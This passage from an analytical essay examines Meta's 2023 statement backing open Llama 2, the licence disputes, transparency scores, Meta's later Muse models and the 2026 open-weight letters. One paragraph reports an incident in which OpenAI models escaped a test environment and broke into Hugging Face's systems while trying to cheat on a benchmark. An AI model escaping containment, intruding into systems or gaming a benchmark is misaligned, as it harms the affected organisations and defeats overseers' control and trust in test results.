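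Hinton was blunter, and Benzinga took its headline *"Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too"* from his sarcastic reply to LeCun. He had left Google that May to speak freely about AI's risks, so his warnings are hard to explain as service to a company. LeCun had already rejected the nuclear comparison, arguing that bombs are designed to destroy cities and AI to amplify human intelligence. That is a fair objection to treating Llama 2 like a bomb, but a technology's purpose does not determine how people will use it.

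LeCun was right that some of his opponents wanted to restrict open models. Balakrishnan and McIntyre reported in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* that Hinton had called for a ban and compared releasing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. But this was not the usual position among people worried about extinction. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, argued that nobody can permanently secure an open-weight model against misuse, yet reported that most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral.

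LeCun was still making his case in 2026, in a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week transcribed by Belshaw (2026) in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. By then some companies were openly supporting both causes. On 24 July 2026 Microsoft organised a letter defending open-weight models, while the Trump administration was considering restricting Chinese ones. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies behind the letter, including Meta and OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that four days later the chief scientists of Meta and OpenAI joined more than 1,200 AI workers in asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary.

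Amodei signed the second letter but not the first. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reported that he considered a ban on open models protectionist and ineffective, and opposed it. He thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier, and wide access at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

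## How was it reported, and have its claims about openness held up?

The statement got little press attention, and few of the journalists who noticed it questioned it. Its claims about openness have only partly held up. Llama 2 was not open to everyone, and Meta kept the training data secret, although it disclosed more about the model than rivals did about theirs. Since the Llama line ended, Meta has kept some of its best models closed.

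### Press coverage

Several major stories about the launch did not mention the statement. One was a Reuters report, which TechCentral republished on 19 July 2023. It covered the commercial stakes at length and quoted a signatory, Amjad Masad, who runs the coding service Replit. He said that "Commercial Llama could change the picture", since more than 80% of projects on Replit used OpenAI's models. The reporters may not have known that he had signed the statement.

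Neither of Fortune's two stories mentions the statement. Confino summarised the safety argument for and against openness, while Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, concentrated on the licence. Axios also left the statement out of its launch report and *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023), a follow-up about Nick Clegg's efforts to play down the dangers. These omissions are understandable, because reporters had a new model, a partnership with Microsoft and an unusual licence to cover, all more newsworthy than a company's list of its own supporters.

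PYMNTS, a business news site, gave the statement more space than most outlets did. It printed all three sentences and called them a "public letter" from "a slew of technology leaders", naming Nvidia, IBM, Zoom and Dropbox among their employers. It reported that many of the signatories' firms had partnered with Meta, but did not mention that Marc Andreessen and Drew Houston of Dropbox sat on Meta's board. "Technology leaders" is also a poor description of the signatories, since more than a third of the early names were academics.

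CryptoSlate made a different mistake, treating an endorsement by outsiders as a promise by Meta. It reported that the company had published a statement "declaring it intends to take a responsible approach to AI". The signatories supported responsible innovation in general and said nothing about what Meta would do. Meta is partly to blame for the confusion, since it published the statement on its own site without explaining who wrote it.

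Ars Technica was more suspicious and thought Meta might be trying to pre-empt criticism. The sharpest criticism came from Alex Heath of The Verge in a newsletter column later that week, *The biggest AI release since ChatGPT* (2023). He found it "a bit rich" to promise that Llama 2 would let everyone benefit when the licence shut out some large companies. He added that many signatories had close ties to Meta and Zuckerberg.

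Heath gave no names or numbers for the ties. His "many" is fair, since at least 17 of the eventual 99 signatories had documented connections. Whether his complaint about "everyone" is fair depends on who was excluded.

### Could everyone benefit?

The 700 million clause affected very few companies. Heath thought its main targets were Snapchat and the messaging app Telegram, because most other services of that size belonged to companies with their own AI models. Robison also listed TikTok and WeChat. Rajesh Kandaswamy, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told her that Meta seemed to want the model to be widely used, but not by its large competitors. Meta's spokesperson Nisha Deo correctly told Heath that Llama 2 was "free for the vast majority of users".

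The companies it excluded had huge audiences, however. Snapchat had more than 750 million monthly users, and its owner was paying OpenAI to power its chatbot. If Meta refused Snap a licence, those users would not get a Llama-based chatbot in the app, but they could still use one elsewhere, so the public would probably lose little. Meta protected its competitive position with little damage to its reputation for openness, at least among people who were not licensing specialists.

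The Open Source Initiative objected on principle, saying Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The Initiative's definition forbids a licence from discriminating against people or groups, as Meta's user threshold does, or restricting fields of use, as its acceptable use policy does.

The Open Source Initiative objected even to restrictions meant to prevent harms such as terrorism, arguing that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. Engineers put Linux, a free operating system, into medical devices and rockets because its licence did not limit them to foreseen uses. Meta's policy ruled out work on critical infrastructure and controlled substances, though some of that work could be very valuable. The Initiative also saw a problem with requiring users to obey the law, because laws conflict between countries and some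 are unjust.

This was an objection to Meta's marketing more than to the statement, because the signatories avoided the phrase "open source". But the Open Source Initiative based its case on a word the signatories had also used, "everyone". It described open source as a promise that "everyone gets to share no matter who you are".

The Initiative's objection also shows a tension between the two aims in the statement's second sentence, responsible innovation and open innovation. Meta counted its acceptable use policy as part of being responsible, but a true open source licence could not contain it. Robison noted that many people in AI defended such restrictions as a way to prevent misuse.

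Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source* quoted Amanda Brock of OpenUK, which had backed the release despite its licence, describing it as a step towards moving AI "from the hands of the few to the many". ZDNET's *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model* (2023) noted that the Initiative had not approved the licence, but still called the release "a major step forward" for developers. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was far more open than other state-of-the-art language models of recent years.

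Even the Initiative's executive director, Stefano Maffulli, said in The Register's *Meta's Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) that he was happy to see Meta widening access to powerful AI. So both organisations read the licence in the same way and welcomed what it allowed. The Initiative cared more about the label, because if a company can call a restricted licence open source, developers can no longer rely on the term to tell them what they are allowed to do.

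In a later post, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Initiative complained that Meta was still using the term "open source" and that the Llama 3 licences also failed its definition. It urged readers to lobby Zuckerberg and LeCun to change the licences.

### Visibility and scrutiny

The signatories had also credited open innovation with bringing "visibility" to AI, but Meta did not disclose the training data. Deo told Heath that the company had "intentionally withheld" it "for competitive reasons", not because of copyright. Heath noted that copyright lawsuits against AI companies were increasing at the time and that the companies' leaders increasingly preferred not to publicise their data.

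The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares Meta with nine other developers. Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published it in October 2023, three months after the launch. They asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each developer's main model, such as whether the company disclosed its data sources, the computing power it used, the model's risks and how people were using the model. They relied on public information and let the companies contest the scores.

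Llama 2 came first with 54 points out of 100. BLOOMZ, another open-weight model, scored 53. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48, Google's PaLM 2 scored 40, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 36 and Amazon's Titan Text scored 12. The average was 37.

These scores give the signatories some support. Meta was more transparent than its rivals, and the two highest scores went to models that anyone could download. But Meta's score of 54 means it left almost half the questions unanswered, including most of those about training data. It scored only six points higher than GPT-4, whose weights were private. A developer can publish a model's weights and still reveal little about how it made the model or what effects the model has.

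Meta had lost its lead by the December 2025 edition, in which Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues gave it 31 points, behind Anthropic with 46 and OpenAI with 35, both known for closed models. They had revised the questions, so the drop from 54 is not an exact measure of how much Meta changed, but this doesn't affect the comparison between companies in 2025.

The signatories' claim about "scrutiny" has held up better. An incident in July 2026 showed a related advantage of having the weights, though it did not involve Llama 2. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models it could run itself. This is good evidence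 that defenders sometimes need models they control, but it is only one case, and attackers can use the same models.

Access to a model's weights also does not let outsiders check everything about it. After Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, critics alleged that its training data contained the answers to benchmark tests, according to *Life After Llama* in *The Batch*, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. People could download Llama 4 and test it on new questions, but they could not inspect the training data to check the allegation.

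### Who gained from openness?

The statement's broadest promise was a "stake" for everyone in developing AI. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker disputed this kind of claim in *Open (For Business)*, an August 2023 paper. They accepted that open releases can make AI systems more transparent and easier to reuse and adapt. But they argued that openness does not by itself spread power, because a few large companies control most of the computing power, data and development tools needed to build and run these systems. A start-up that downloads a free model usually still has to rent computers from one of these companies.

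They also argued that a company can gain from giving its work away. Outside developers find faults and add features for free, and if they build with the company's tools, it can easily add their improvements to its own products. Meta's PyTorch was one of their examples. In their view, companies also use talk of openness to resist regulation.

Zuckerberg had already described much of this plan. In April 2023 he told investors that for Meta it was "way better if the industry standardises on the basic tools that we're using", according to the Reuters story that TechCentral republished. He explained that Meta would benefit from other people's improvements and was not selling a cloud service that it needed to protect. Microsoft did have a cloud business, but its spokesman told Reuters that offering developers a choice of models would help the company stay the leading platform for AI work.

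Outsiders still gained something. Masad told Reuters that open models were taking market share from closed ones because developers could run them cheaply and depend less on a supplier. A free model can therefore both weaken OpenAI and strengthen Meta and Microsoft. Widder, West and Whittaker were right that users who download a model do not get a say in how its maker builds the next one. Llama 2 gave many people a stake in AI in the sense that they could use and alter the model, but it gave them very little control over AI development, as Meta's decisions after 2025 showed.

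### Meta's models after Llama

Llama 4 was the last model in the Llama line. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang, who had signed the statement two years earlier, its chief AI officer. Meta then reorganised its AI work around Wang. Its first new model after that was Muse Spark, whose weights it kept private. *Life After Llama* reported concern among developers, many of whom had built their projects on Llama.

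Wang had endorsed opening only "today's Llama models", so this did not contradict the statement he had signed. Developers who had built on Llama could keep using the versions they had downloaded, but Meta could stop releasing new models at any time.

Meta then partly changed course again. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a family of small open-weight models that run on a laptop, along with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta had trained them by distillation from Muse Spark, meaning that the smaller models learned from the larger model's outputs. Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

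In the essay Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI, much as Meta had in 2023. He also defended distillation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* quoted him on protecting "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". But Meta's Llama 2 licence had forbidden people to use the model's output to improve rival language models. By 2026 Meta was behind its main American competitors and had more to gain from learning from their models.

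Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, criticised the essay in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something exponentially smarter than people, and called on governments to pause advanced AI development. Another critic, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI mattered, but thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems. Widder, West and Whittaker had made a similar argument three years earlier.

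Meta kept its promise on 15 October 2026, when it released the weights under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the promised model. The model has 816 billion parameters, more than eleven times as many as the largest Llama 2. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says that it gave the model extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework. Meta published detailed results with the model but left the full evaluation report for later.

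The terms again have limits. Meta describes them as "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free", a more modest claim than the "everyone" of 2023. It also calls the model open-weight, which is more accurate than the "open source" label it used for Llama 2, although Zuckerberg still referred to open source in his essay. Chen's (2026) headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reflected both the change and its limits.

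By October, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model, and the company was opening some strong models while keeping a better one for itself. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September and would not say whether it would open the weights. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta had also launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced system that it wanted to keep proprietary.

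### The July 2026 letter

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's July letter, is much more political than the 2023 statement. Meta signed the letter while Muse Spark was still closed. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, all companies and other organisations, whereas Meta's 2023 list named individuals. Of the 42 companies and investment firms on Meta's list, 16 signed the new letter, including Nvidia, Hugging Face, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz and Wang's former company, Scale.

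The 2023 signatories had asked governments for nothing, but the 2026 group wanted policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and asked for narrow legal remedies against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models.

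Microsoft and its co-signatories were also franker than Meta about the dangers. In their letter they acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of a model once they release it, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need capable models too, and that many independent testers will find faults that one company would miss. Meta made the same safety argument in 2023 but left out the main objection to it. Like Meta, they rely heavily on the analogy with open-source software and give no measurements comparing the safety of open and closed models.

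The promised beneficiaries also changed. The 2023 statement, for which Meta recruited signatories from Africa, Latin America and Asia, made its promise to "everyone". The 2026 letter is about American leadership, competition and prosperity, although some of the companies behind it, such as Mistral, SAP and Nokia, are European. An appeal to the national interest was more likely to sway an administration worried about China.

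Axios thought a company's business model helped predict its position on open weights. This fits the signatories of the 2023 statement better than those of the 2026 letter, which OpenAI and Google signed within days although both offer mostly closed models. Signing required little of them, because the letter did not commit anyone to releasing a model.
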